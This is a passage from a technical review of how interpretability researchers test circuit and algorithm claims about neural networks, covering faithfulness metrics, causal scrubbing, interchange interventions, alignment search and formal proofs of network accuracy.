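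This is consistent with the earlier finding that the IOI circuit is minimal. Wang and colleagues tested whole heads, and could remove a head's backups before measuring that head's effect. Shi and colleagues tested individual connections with the rest of the circuit in place, so a connection with a good backup could look unnecessary.

Failures are more informative than passes, because a circuit can pass equivalence or independence when the test has too little data to detect a difference. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this happens. Equivalence, like average faithfulness, can also miss differences that cancel out across prompts. In the example with two prompts, the circuit scores lower than the model on one and higher on the other, so it outscores the model exactly half the time and satisfies the null hypothesis.

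Two easier tests compare the circuit with random ones. Here a circuit has to reject the null hypothesis to pass:

- For sufficiency, the null hypothesis is that the circuit has less than a 90% chance of being more faithful than a random circuit.
- For partial necessity, it is that ablating the circuit has at most a 90% chance of doing more damage than ablating a random circuit.

All four circuits from trained models did well on sufficiency. The IOI and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. Ablating any of the four did more damage than ablating random circuits of the same size from the rest of the network. The docstring circuit no longer passed this ablation test when the random circuits could come from anywhere in the model.

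One result casts doubt on the necessity test. Shi and colleagues found that, for the IOI and greater-than tasks, ablating the candidate circuit did more damage than ablating the entire model. This happened when they replaced signals with those from a similar prompt, but not when they set the signals to zero. They conclude that the damage from ablation is not enough to judge a circuit.

Comparisons with random circuits are now a common control. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) trained an agent to find circuits in GPT-2 small and checked that random circuits of the same size were unfaithful, that ablating each circuit destroyed the behavior, and that the circuits included components earlier researchers had identified. The comparison with random circuits is a weak test, because a few hundred connections drawn at random from about 32,000 may hardly link the input to the output. Shi and colleagues instead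 built their random circuits from complete paths. Recovering the components of a published circuit is also only as convincing as the evidence for that circuit.

### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

Researchers often use faithfulness to choose between circuits as well as to judge one. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether it picks the better of two circuits of equal size. They measured faithfulness by KL divergence on one set of prompts. On another set, they measured Q, the share of answers on which the circuit agreed with the full model. A pair is misranked if

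Q(B) > Q(W), but F(W) > F(B)

where F is faithfulness, B is the circuit with better agreement and W the one with worse agreement.

They ran four automated methods for finding circuits on IOI, greater-than, docstring completion and an acronym task. When signals from donor prompts replaced those outside the circuit, the worse circuit had the better faithfulness score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. With zeros instead, the range was 37.6% to 44.1%. Better search can't solve this problem, because the better circuit was already available and scored worse.

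Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to "context distortion". A head inside the circuit normally receives signals from many components, including some outside the circuit. Ablating those outside components changes the head's input, which may make the head behave as it never would in the intact model. Suppose a head copies a name only when its total input exceeds 2, and in the intact model it gets 1.5 from inside the circuit and a steady 1 from outside. Setting the outside signal to zero leaves 1.5, so the head stops copying. A circuit without this head may then look more faithful just because the ablation disrupts it less.

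To test the explanation, the researchers chose 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the intact model's signals outside the circuits. The better circuit then had the higher faithfulness score in 96 of the pairs. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of outside signals was enough. They tried up to 50 combinations per pair, so some reversals could have been luck, but each one also had to work on new prompts. The restored signals may also have supplied information that the circuit could not compute itself. The experiment is good evidence that the replacements contributed to the misrankings, but it doesn't provide a better score.

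With donor signals, the preferred circuit in a misranked pair agreed with the model on average only 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points less than the other circuit did. The test set had 100 prompts with three donors each, so for a task with one answer per prompt, one point is three answers out of 300. Some misrankings may therefore be near ties, or cases where overall probabilities and top answers rank two good circuits differently. With zeros as replacements, the average gap for one method was 11.75 points, which is harder to dismiss.

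Q, the measure they use to evaluate the score, has the same weakness as the score because it also uses ablation with donor signals. A "worse" circuit is therefore one that does worse under that ablation, and Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without being the mechanism that produces them. There is no obvious neutral alternative, since a circuit can't run without something in place of the missing signals.

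Except on greater-than, Q gives a circuit credit for reproducing the model's mistakes, which makes it a better exclusion test than task accuracy. The published docstring circuit agreed with its model on only 34% of answers, while the published IOI circuit agreed on 99%. The IOI figure is weak evidence about whether the circuit reproduces mistakes, because 100 prompts contain fewer than one mistake on average if the model errs as rarely as it did in the original study.

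### One mechanism or many circuits

The circuit that researchers find depends on choices they make, including how faithful it has to be. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), a standard model needed 1,000 connections to reach 85% faithfulness on IOI, 4,000 to reach 90%, and 16,000 to reach 95%. A second model, trained to resist adversarial inputs, needed 1,000, 1,000 and 2,000 for the same targets. Depending on the target, a comparison of the two models could show equally large circuits or an eightfold difference, so researchers need to fix the target before the search.

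The IOI circuit specifies individual connections, but Wang and colleagues tested it by ablating whole components. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) ablated the connections instead and found that the circuit's score is highly sensitive to such choices.

The prompts have a large effect too. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) uses an automated method to find IOI circuits on one kind of prompt, then scores them on others. A circuit found on prompts with two people had a faithfulness of 0.07 on those prompts and −0.62 on prompts with three. The circuit found on prompts with three people scored even lower on them, at −0.85, so the first circuit's drop may not be a failure to generalize. At this circuit size, 5% of all connections, the method apparently couldn't find a good circuit for three-person prompts. A transfer test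 is hard to interpret unless the circuit works on the kind of prompt used to find it.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) began with circuits that mostly worked. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia language models that had to copy a word from earlier in a random sequence. The words came from different frequency bands, such as rare or very common words. Circuits from different bands contained somewhat different connections, which might suggest that the models copy rare and common words differently.

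The connections that appeared in only one band's circuits were not specialized to that band. Adding them to a shared core improved accuracy on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own band. Even repeated searches within one band found different circuits. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three searches, but the circuits performed almost equally well on each other's test data. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the search picks one of many interchangeable circuits for the same mechanism.

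They also checked that their tests could detect different mechanisms. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation that the rules used different components. The tests found the difference in all six of these models. A second task, on subject-verb agreement, gave results similar to those for copying.

Keeping every outgoing connection of a selected component, instead of only the selected connections, raised the shared core's accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points. An incomplete circuit can therefore look nearly perfect if the test includes connections that are not part of the claimed circuit.

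*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) argues against the view that such circuits share one mechanism. Mahale searched for IOI circuits in GPT-2 small with 15,840 combinations of defensible settings, such as the search method, the ablation and the faithfulness metric. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a short claim about which layers dominate and how many components take part. Of the 7,561 combinations that produced a claim, two chosen at random disagreed 73.2% of the time. The most common claim attributed the behavior to early layers, and the second most common to late layers.

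Much of this disagreement concerns circuit size. When Mahale removed size from the claim and compared only circuits of the same size, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed about the dominant layers. Claims from random circuits of equal size disagreed more often, so the circuits are not arbitrary. But the median pair shared only 4% of its connections.

Mahale's main evidence for different mechanisms is a kappa of 0.015. Kappa measures how much more often two circuits are right on the same prompts than chance would predict, so a value near zero means hardly more often than chance. However, about a third of the circuits had only ten connections and were right only about half the time, so they may provide little evidence about any mechanism. Kappa was also near zero for the largest circuits, which were right about 95% of the time, but two such circuits would agree on about 90% of prompts by chance,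 which leaves few disagreements to compare.

The two studies used different models and tasks, and Mahale included circuits that perform far worse than those of Bayat Makou and colleagues. There is good evidence that one mechanism can yield many circuits for copying, but the question is open for IOI. Either way, a single search doesn't justify claiming that the connections it left out play no part. If another circuit that shares few connections with the original performs equally well, the original is probably incomplete, like C1 in the model with two identical circuits.

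### Checks for a circuit claim

1. Before searching, fix the prompts, the ablation, the faithfulness target, and whether the claim concerns components or individual connections.
2. Compare the circuit and the model on each prompt, including many on which the model errs. Report how often the circuit gives the model's answers and how often the model gives the circuit's.
3. Read the worst cases, and report a high percentile of the divergence along with the average.
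4. Search actively for subsets whose removal affects the circuit and the model differently. Then check each component's effect with its backups removed.
5. Compare the circuit with random circuits made of complete paths, and with a simpler rival of the kind that beat the IOI circuit on faithfulness.
6. Repeat the evaluation with at least one other ablation, keeping only the connections that the claim includes.
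7. Rerun the search on new prompts and with other reasonable settings. If the circuits differ but work equally well, claim only that each is sufficient, and treat the connections that recur as the best candidates for the mechanism.

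## Testing a claim about which algorithm the network runs

A circuit specifies which parts of a network produce a behavior, but not what each part computes. A claim about the algorithm adds this by naming intermediate variables. For a network that recognizes balanced parentheses, the claim might be that one attention head checks whether a string has as many opening as closing parentheses. If the head does nothing else, its activation on one string with equal numbers should be able to replace its activation on any other such string without affecting the network's performance. The claim therefore predicts the results of a huge number of swaps, which a tester can carry out.

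### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes a systematic way to test such a claim. The researcher writes the hypothesis as a small diagram of variables and matches each variable to a part of the network. The procedure then replaces as many activations as the hypothesis allows and measures how much performance the network loses.

In one example, a network receives three numbers. Components A, B and C read them, and D combines the results. The hypothesis is that A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, B does the same for the second, and D checks whether at least one of them is. The third number and component C shouldn't matter. Scrubbing the network on the input (5, 6, 7) could go like this:

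1. Start with D. Its value on (5, 6, 7) should be "yes", so pick any other input for which it should be "yes", such as (2, 9, 1).
2. On (2, 9, 1), A's value should be "no" and B's "yes". For A, pick any input whose first number is at most 3, such as (1, 7, 8). For B, pick any input whose second number is greater than 3, such as (6, 5, 0).
3. Only the first number should matter to A, so keep the 1, take the other two numbers from a random input, and run A on the result, say (1, 4, 9). In the same way, keep the 5 for B and run it on, say, (8, 5, 2).
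4. C shouldn't matter at all, so run it on a random input.
5. Feed the three activations into D, and check whether the network still gives the right answer for (5, 6, 7).

If the hypothesis is right, the network should do as well as before, even though none of its components has seen the original input. The replacements come from real inputs because the claim is only that an activation carries no further relevant information. The network might still break if the activation were zero. After many repetitions, the score is

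performance recovered = (L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_original)

where L is the loss, a measure of how wrong the answers are, and L_shuffled is the loss after randomly reassigning the correct answers.

### Which mistakes scrubbing can find

Suppose A really checks whether the first number is greater than 5. The hypothesis treats 4 and 8 as equivalent but the network doesn't, so some swaps will lead to wrong answers. The same happens if C matters after all, or if B also reads the third number. Causal scrubbing is an exclusion test because it tests swaps that the hypothesis predicts will be harmless.

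Scrubbing doesn't test for the opposite mistake. Suppose A only checks whether the number is greater than 3, but the hypothesis is that A passes on the exact number. Scrubbing will then only replace a 5 with another 5, so performance doesn't drop and the hypothesis passes. To find the error, the tester would have to compare A's activations for a 5 and an 8, which are the same even though they should differ under the hypothesis. In the extreme case, the hypothesis is that every component depends on the whole input. This allows no real swaps, so the hypothesis recovers 100% of the performance without explaining anything.

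Scores are hard to compare between hypotheses that allow different numbers of swaps. Redwood Research tested a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses. The basic claim was that two heads check that the string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and starts with an opening one, while a third head checks that the nesting depth never becomes negative. The test recovered 88% of performance when a more detailed account of the first two heads was added to this claim, 84% when a detailed account of the third head was added instead, and 72% when both were added. The most informative hypothesis got the lowest score because it allowed the most swaps, combining up to 51 different inputs in a single run.

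For a model that completes repeated text, a simple version of the two-head explanation recovered only 35%. The researchers then let information reach the second head through additional paths, and the score rose to 86%. Each addition also made the hypothesis harder to falsify, so the increase doesn't by itself show that the additions were right. The 86% is still informative because the final version rules out far more than the claim that everything matters.

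A false hypothesis can pass for other reasons. If two properties always occur together in the data, like being a doctor and being a man in the translation example, they permit the same swaps. Errors can also cancel, as they can in average faithfulness. For instance, if a hypothesis ignores the IOI heads that oppose the right answer, the test scrambles their output, which may improve the network's answers and hide a loss elsewhere. Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary add details to the hypothesis wherever they change the score most.

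In a later review, one of the authors wrote that the project's main contribution had been negative results, and that the team gave up interpretability research a few months afterwards. The author suspected that one reason few others had adopted the method was that it makes explanations look bad. Another researcher replied that an explanation of how small networks do modular addition had held up quite well under scrubbing.

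### Swaps that should change the answer

Interchange interventions also include swaps that should matter. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes how a tester uses activation patching to copy one part's activation from a run on a source input into a run on a base input. The tester then does the same to the algorithm, giving the matching variable its value from the source input. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of these swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. If the two always respond to interventions the same way, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

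One of their examples is a network that computes "x₁ and x₂" for inputs of 0 or 1. It has two hidden units and answers "true" if their sum is greater than 1.8:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network is right on all four inputs, but a test of h₁ rules out the natural guess that h₁ stores x₁ and h₂ stores x₂. The test uses (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. With x₁ from the source, the algorithm computes "1 and 1", which is true. With h₁ = 0.60 from the source and h₂ = 0.94 from the base, the sum is 1.54, so the network answers "false" instead.

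However, this is the only one of the 16 combinations of base and source on which the two disagree, so the wrong guess has an IIA of 94%. A unit with no influence on the answer would still score 75%, because most of the swaps shouldn't change anything:

| Swaps of x₁ | Number | Agreement if h₁ stores x₁ | Agreement for a unit with no influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should change the answer | 4 | 3 | 0 |
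| Should not change it | 12 | 12 | 12 |

IIA tests a claim in both directions, but like accuracy, it can be high even when the claim fails on the rarer kind of case. Reporting the two rows separately makes those failures visible.

The network stores x₁ and x₂ separately, but each is spread across more than one hidden unit because the hidden units are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees. If the tester rotates the activations back, swaps one coordinate and then restores the rotation, the network's output matches the algorithm's on all 16 swaps. A tester who swapped only single units would have wrongly concluded that the network doesn't run this algorithm.

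### Learning the alignment

In a larger network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Geiger and colleagues therefore use gradient descent to find a rotation under which the network's answers after a swap match the algorithm's. They call this distributed alignment search.

They applied it to a network that sees two pairs of objects and decides whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. An algorithm that compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results reached an IIA of 100%. They also fine-tuned a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the sentences differ in a single word. The algorithm they tested on this model had one variable, for whether the first of the two differing words entails the second, as "dog" entails "mammal", and its IIA was also 100%.

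Further analysis showed that the part of the language model aligned with this variable stored the identities of the two words, from which later parts could work out the relation. Swapping both identities at once has the same effect on the answer as swapping the relation, so IIA could not distinguish the two explanations. The network for pairs of objects passed this further check, because its representation of "these two match" could not be broken down into the two objects. A perfect IIA therefore does not show whether a network has already computed a variable at a given point or only holds the information needed to compute it.

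### Any algorithm fits any network

A rotation is a very limited kind of alignment. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without any limits, every algorithm for a task fits every network that meets five conditions:

- There are countably many possible inputs, as there are for text.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- From every layer, some activation leads to each possible answer.
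- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own place.
- The network solves the task.

The proof constructs the alignment layer by layer, roughly as follows:

1. Recode the activations so that every single coordinate of the new code identifies the input. This is possible because there are more real numbers than inputs, so each input can have its own number in every coordinate.
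2. Assign a coordinate to each of the algorithm's variables in that layer, and leave at least one unassigned. Each coordinate now contains enough information to work out its variable.
3. Consider a swap that puts one coordinate from the source into the code for the base. The result combines numbers from two different inputs, which never happens when the network runs normally. The alignment is therefore free to translate this combination into any activation that isn't already in use.
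4. Work out what the algorithm would answer after the swap, and choose an activation that makes the network give that answer. The third condition guarantees that there is one, and there are enough of them to give each combination its own.

For the "x₁ and x₂" network, the earlier swap combines the code for (1, 1) in one coordinate with the code for (0, 1) in the other. The algorithm's answer is "true", so the alignment maps the combination to an activation where h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8. The alignment is a lookup table that already contains the algorithm's answers, and the network only reads them out.

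The theorem guarantees that such an alignment exists, but not that training can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained alignments of increasing complexity, using reversible neural networks. They tried to match Pythia language models to an algorithm for IOI whose one variable records the order of the names. The 410-million-parameter model started to learn the task around training step 3,000. With an eight-layer alignment, IIA was nearly perfect throughout the model's training, even at the start, when its weights were random. Smaller models that never learned the task could also be aligned, so in practice even the fifth condition was unnecessary.

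No good alignment was found for one of five other training runs of the same model. On the task with pairs of objects, an algorithm that begins by just copying the first object stayed at an IIA of around 50%. The alignment could fit 1,000 training swaps for this algorithm almost perfectly, but not 1.28 million, presumably because the lookup table became too large for it. These failures give little reassurance to someone who relies on IIA, because they depend on the capacity of the alignment and don't show which algorithm the network runs.

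### Restricting the alignment and testing it on new cases

The simplest response is to allow only linear alignments, such as rotations. The proof doesn't apply to these, and on IOI their IIA rose roughly with the model's ability to do the task. But their IIA was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a linear alignment may learn part of the task. The restriction also assumes that networks store variables linearly. Small recurrent networks are known to violate this assumption, and a linear search could reject the correct algorithm for such a network.

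The tester can also report IIA for several levels of alignment complexity. As the Pythia model trained, simpler alignments became sufficient, until one or two layers were enough for a perfect score, so the simplest alignment that works seems to reveal something about the network. But nobody has a principled way to trade accuracy against complexity, and Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers had the same argument about probes and never settled it. The tester can at least fit the same kind of alignment to a control model with random weights. In the main IOI experiment, an eight-layer alignment would have failed this check, because it did as well on the random model as on the trained one.

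Testing on new cases has given the clearest separation so far between the trained and random models. The main experiment used new test sentences that reused names from training. When the researchers used different names for training and testing, the complex alignment stayed perfect on the trained model, where a linear alignment also did reasonably well. The complex alignment no longer worked on the random model, as expected if that alignment was a lookup table with no entries for unfamiliar names. The result comes from a single model and task, but it shows that ordinary held-out data can be too easy. The test cases need to differ from the training cases in whatever a lookup table could have memorized.

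Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, defend generalization on philosophical grounds. They are willing to accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm the theorem allows, since the alignment gives someone a way to control the network, at least in principle. But they say that not all of these algorithms explain the network's behavior, because a good explanation should also predict unobserved cases.

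They imagine a child who can tell whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces are alike in the sense above. If the child compares within each pair and then compares the results, the same method should work when arrows replace the faces. If the child fails with arrows, the supposed variable for "these two are the same" represents at most sameness of shapes or faces. A claim about a network's algorithm can be tested in the same way if it also covers inputs that weren't used to find the alignment. Geiger, Harding and Icard don't require alignments to be linear. They expect the right restriction on alignments to depend on the system and the task.

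### Thousands of explanations for four inputs

Many explanations can pass even strict tests on a simple network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with six hidden neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to try every circuit, and they found 85 that always gave the right answer. Each circuit had, on average, 535.8 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates. They also took two different algorithms for XOR and looked for ways to align them with the network. They found 159 alignments with an IIA of 100%, including some for each algorithm.

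XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise the researchers added, so more data would not narrow the explanations to one. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations per network from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one alignment. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

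Completeness and minimality tests would probably reject many of these circuits, which only had to produce the right answers on their own. Méloux and colleagues also count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network, though both could be true if the network does the same computation twice. The two algorithms that reached a perfect IIA are harder to explain away, since IIA was supposed to show which algorithm the network runs. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't single one out, because several were equally simple.

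If all the surviving explanations predict the same answers on every input in the scope, someone who only needs those predictions can use any of them. But someone who wants to monitor or edit an intermediate variable has to know that it exists and where it is, and the explanations differ on this. Ablating a neuron that one explanation includes and another leaves out could help decide between them.

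### Checking every step

Causal scrubbing and IIA both test an algorithm against the network's final answers. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) argue that this leaves the intermediate steps unchecked. They define an interpretation as a program whose steps match successive parts of the network, and propose four axioms for it. An abstraction function translates the network's activations into the program's symbols, much like a probe, and a concretization function translates symbols back into activations.

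Their main example is a small transformer that solves 2-SAT problems. Each problem is a list of ten clauses about at most five variables, and each clause contains two conditions, at least one of which must hold. The network must decide whether any assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. According to the interpretation, the first block of the network parses the list into clauses, and the second tries the possible assignments, of which there are at most 32.

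| Axiom | What the tester compares | What a failure reveals |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prefix equivalence | Symbols read from the network after a step, and the program's symbols after running from the start | A predicted intermediate value does not occur |
| 2. Component equivalence | The same, but the program runs only this step, starting from symbols read from the network | This particular step is wrong |
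| 3. Prefix replaceability | The network's answer, and its answer when the program replaces everything up to this step | Later parts need something the program gets wrong or leaves out |
| 4. Component replaceability | The same, but the program replaces only this step | The same, for this step alone |

Each axiom allows a small error rate, which the tester estimates by counting violations on random inputs. All four are exclusion tests, but only axioms 3 and 4 test whether the network works without everything the program leaves out. Suppose the second block also used the order of the clauses, which the parsed list omits. Axioms 1 and 2 could still hold, because the clauses would be correct. Replacing the first block's output with activations rebuilt from the clauses would remove the order, and the network's answers would change.

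The axioms also test coverage, since a value that the network has but the program didn't predict counts as a violation too. But both kinds of error go into a single rate, so mistakes about a rare symbol may barely change it. Palumbo and colleagues used equal numbers of solvable and unsolvable problems, which prevents this for the final answer but not necessarily for the intermediate symbols.

Testing each step separately isn't enough, because errors can accumulate. If a program has 20 steps and each is wrong on a different 2% of inputs, the whole program could be wrong on as many as 40%. This is why there are separate axioms for whole prefixes of the program. According to Palumbo and colleagues, a well-known study of modular addition gave evidence like that required by axioms 2 and 4, but none for axioms 1 and 3.

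Palumbo and colleagues consider the axioms necessary but perhaps not sufficient, and an extreme case shows why. A program could carry the entire input along unchanged and look up the network's answer in a table at the last step. If different inputs always produce different activations, an abstraction function can recover the input from the activations after every step, and a concretization function can rebuild the activations by running the first part of the network on that input. This program satisfies all four axioms exactly, whatever the network does internally. It fails only the requirement that people can understand it, which Palumbo and colleagues leave to human judgment. Testers can make such a program harder to construct by limiting in advance how complex the two functions may be.

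## Proving a claim for every input

A proof can show that a stated failure never occurs in a defined domain, whereas sampling can only put an upper limit, such as the 3/n bound, on how often a claim fails on inputs like those the tester drew. To prove a claim, the tester first has to define both the domain and the failure mathematically, which is easy for "the network outputs the largest of four numbers" but not for "this feature fires on harmful requests".

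If the domain is finite, the simplest proof is to try every input. This requires no understanding of the network, but it quickly becomes infeasible as the domain grows. The solver that checked rules for boosted trees avoided trying every input by using the simple structure of those models. In a neural network, an explanation can provide such structure.

### From an explanation to a bound on accuracy

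In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on small transformers that output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each network has one layer, one attention head, 8,320 parameters and about 16.8 million possible inputs. They trained 151 of them from different random starting points, with an average accuracy of 99.92%.

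According to the explanation, the head attends to each number about 3.4 times as much as to the next smaller number, so most of its attention goes to the largest one, and it copies what it attends to. The order of the numbers has little effect.

To turn an explanation into a proof, Gross and colleagues write a program that reads a network's weights and returns a number. They prove that, for any network with the same architecture, this number never exceeds the network's accuracy. The explanation only determines which shortcuts the program takes, so if it is wrong about some network, the bound will be too low but still true. They call the approach "pessimal ablation" because the proof gives the unexplained parts whatever values would lower accuracy the most.

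The first shortcut relies on the head's output being a weighted average of what it copies. For example, if the network answers 40 on 17, 17, 40, 12 and on 5, 5, 40, 12, along with a few similar inputs, it must also answer 40 on their mixture, 17, 5, 40, 12. The program therefore only has to check inputs with at most three distinct values. The second shortcut relies on attention depending mainly on a number's size. The program groups together all numbers well below the largest and assumes the worst case for the group.

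| Proof | Operations | Average bound on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| First shortcut | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Both shortcuts | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Both shortcuts, with cruder worst cases | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

A bound of 70.2% means that the proof rules out errors on 70.2% of inputs and leaves open whether the network fails on the other 29.8%. In practice, the network gets nearly all of those right too. Whether such a loose bound is useful depends on the safety claim.

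The last two rows show how understanding can tighten a bound without lengthening the proof. Suppose two parts of a network contribute to the right answer's lead. When the last number is small, the first part adds 0 and the second adds 10. When it is large, these amounts swap. The lead is always 10, but a proof that takes the worst case of each part separately gets 0. Someone who knows that the second part depends almost entirely on the last number can add the second part's average for each last number to the first part, then take the worst case, which gives the correct lead of 10.

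Gross and colleagues ran the first two proof strategies in the table and 100 variants of the shorter proofs on all 151 networks. Shorter proofs generally gave looser bounds and left fewer "unexplained dimensions", the values someone would still have to look up to predict the network if the proof's assumptions held. The proof that tries every input left about 2³⁰ of these, the first shortcut left about 2¹⁴, and most of the shorter proofs left about 2¹² or 2¹³.

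Some proof strategies approximate the attention scores by a single pattern, in which only the size of the attended number matters. Among proofs of the same type, networks that fit this pattern better had tighter bounds. In the clearest case, the fit accounted for 41% of the variation in the bounds.

The evidence that understanding shortens proofs is weaker than the evidence that it tightens their bounds. The number of unexplained dimensions comes from the proofs' own assumptions, so it isn't an independent measure of understanding. One strategy that used the single pattern reduced this number from about 2¹³ to 2¹², but it took 2²² operations instead of 2²¹ and its bound was slightly lower, at 67.5%.

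### When small errors add up

The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices. Approximating their product by its main pattern leaves only a small error. To save work, Gross and colleagues also tried approximating each matrix before multiplying. Each error was again small, but they didn't know how the errors would combine, so they had to assume the worst. This made the error bound orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the bound on accuracy became worthless.

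Ten thousand independent errors of plus or minus 0.001 typically add up to about 0.1, but a proof that uses no information about their signs has to allow for a total of 10. If errors add up the same way in the next layer, the gap between the typical error and the proven bound grows again.

Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why such noise stays small. If they are right, better interpretability won't remove the obstacle. They suggest researchers might reason about the typical case instead, but this would give up the guarantee that the claim holds for every input.

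In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found a similar gap when they extended the method to an MLP layer, which the earlier networks lacked. Their networks add two numbers and output the remainder after division by 59. They found that the MLP approximates integrals, with each neuron contributing the area of one rectangle under a curve. The curve's slope never exceeds 2, so a rectangle's height is wrong by at most twice the distance to the point where the neuron evaluates the curve. Adding up these worst cases bounds the error without running the network on any input.

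For the four integrals in the main example, the bounds on the relative error were between 0.48 and 0.70, while the real errors were between 0.03 and 0.05. The bounds don't account for overestimates partly canceling neighboring underestimates. They are still informative, since only a bound of 1 or more would be worthless, but they apply to the MLP's calculation and not to the accuracy of the whole network.

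In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used proofs to compare rival explanations. They trained 100 networks to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Two earlier studies had given different explanations of how networks do this. The proof constructs an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly. It then calculates how far the right answer's score is ahead of the others in that network, and bounds how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealized ones. For every input where the lead is larger than that bound, the real network must be right.

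Using their own explanation, Wu and colleagues proved that 45 of the networks were at least 95% accurate, in about a third of the time it took to try every input. For roughly half of the networks, they could not guarantee any level of accuracy. They examined the failures and found that many of those networks did not work as the explanation claimed.

A failed proof is only weak evidence against an explanation, however. One earlier study's explanation described individual neurons correctly, but a proof based on it gave no guarantee for any network. The explanation may have left out too much, or Wu and colleagues may have translated it into a proof too pessimistically. The earlier study's interventions had the opposite weakness, because they still seemed to support its explanation when the researchers repeated them on a network for which that explanation could not hold.

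### Circuits that provably agree with the network

Images have too many possible pixel values for anyone to try them all, but a proof can still cover a continuous region. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, take three test images of the same class. Their region contains every image that differs from one of the three by at most ε in each pixel. A circuit C of a network G passes if

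|f_C(z) − f_G(z)| ≤ δ for every image z in the region

where f is the score for the correct class, and components outside the circuit are set to zero. To check this, they connect the network and a copy of the circuit to the same input. A verifier, which is a program that proves properties of networks, then tries to show that the two scores can never be more than δ apart. The search starts with the whole network and removes a component whenever the verifier can prove that the condition still holds without it.

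All the resulting circuits pass by construction. The more informative result is how many ordinary circuits pass, when the search checks the same condition only on the three images:

| Network's task | Components | ε | δ | Ordinary circuits that pass | Time per verified search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 0.01 | 2.0 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Small photographs | 72 filters | 0.015 | 2.0 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
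| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 0.001 | 5.0 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| Steering an aircraft on the ground | 8 filters | 0.005 | 0.92 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

An ordinary search took less than a second. The verified circuits were only slightly larger, averaging 15.8 neurons for digits instead of 12.6.

The regions are small, and larger ones make the result less informative. With ε at 0.05 on the digits, no ordinary circuit passed, but the verified circuits contained 28.8 of the 31 neurons on average. The whole network trivially matches its own output, so a guarantee for a circuit that is nearly the whole network explains little.

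The condition also covers only one score, so a circuit can reproduce the score for "3" to within 2.0 and still score "8" higher. Hadad and colleagues repeated the digit experiment with a condition on the top class's lead over the runner-up, and 73% of ordinary circuits passed. When they required circuits to reproduce every class's score to within 4.0, only 6% passed.

The second guarantee concerns the ablation. The image stays fixed, and the circuit must agree with the network whenever the components outside the circuit are set to activations that some image in a region would produce. Between 33% and 63% of circuits found by replacing those activations with zeros or averages passed this test. For the small photographs, a verified search took about 90 minutes and kept 66 of the 72 filters.

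The third guarantee is minimality, which can mean several things. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a network whose output, x₂, is the XOR of six components. The components are v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂, and v₆ = 0.

| Guarantee | Example of a circuit that meets it |
|---|---|
| At least one component is necessary | v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅ |
| Removing any single component breaks the circuit | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
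| Removing any group of components breaks the circuit | v₂, v₄ |
| No smaller circuit works | v₁ |

In the second row, removing v₂ and v₃ together does no harm because they cancel. A search that removes one component at a time can miss this. The search is sure to reach the third guarantee if adding components to a working circuit never breaks it. Hadad and colleagues prove that this holds when the circuit passes both agreement tests at once, the replacement activations come from a region at least as large as the input region, and activations from different inputs can be combined freely. The last condition is hard to meet because activations in one part of a network usually limit what can occur in another.

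The fourth guarantee relies on finding small groups of components whose removal makes the network fail the test. Under the same conditions, every working circuit must contain at least one component from each group, which sets a minimum circuit size. Some of the digit circuits were exactly that size, so no smaller circuit could have worked.

### Stable circuits and reliable averages

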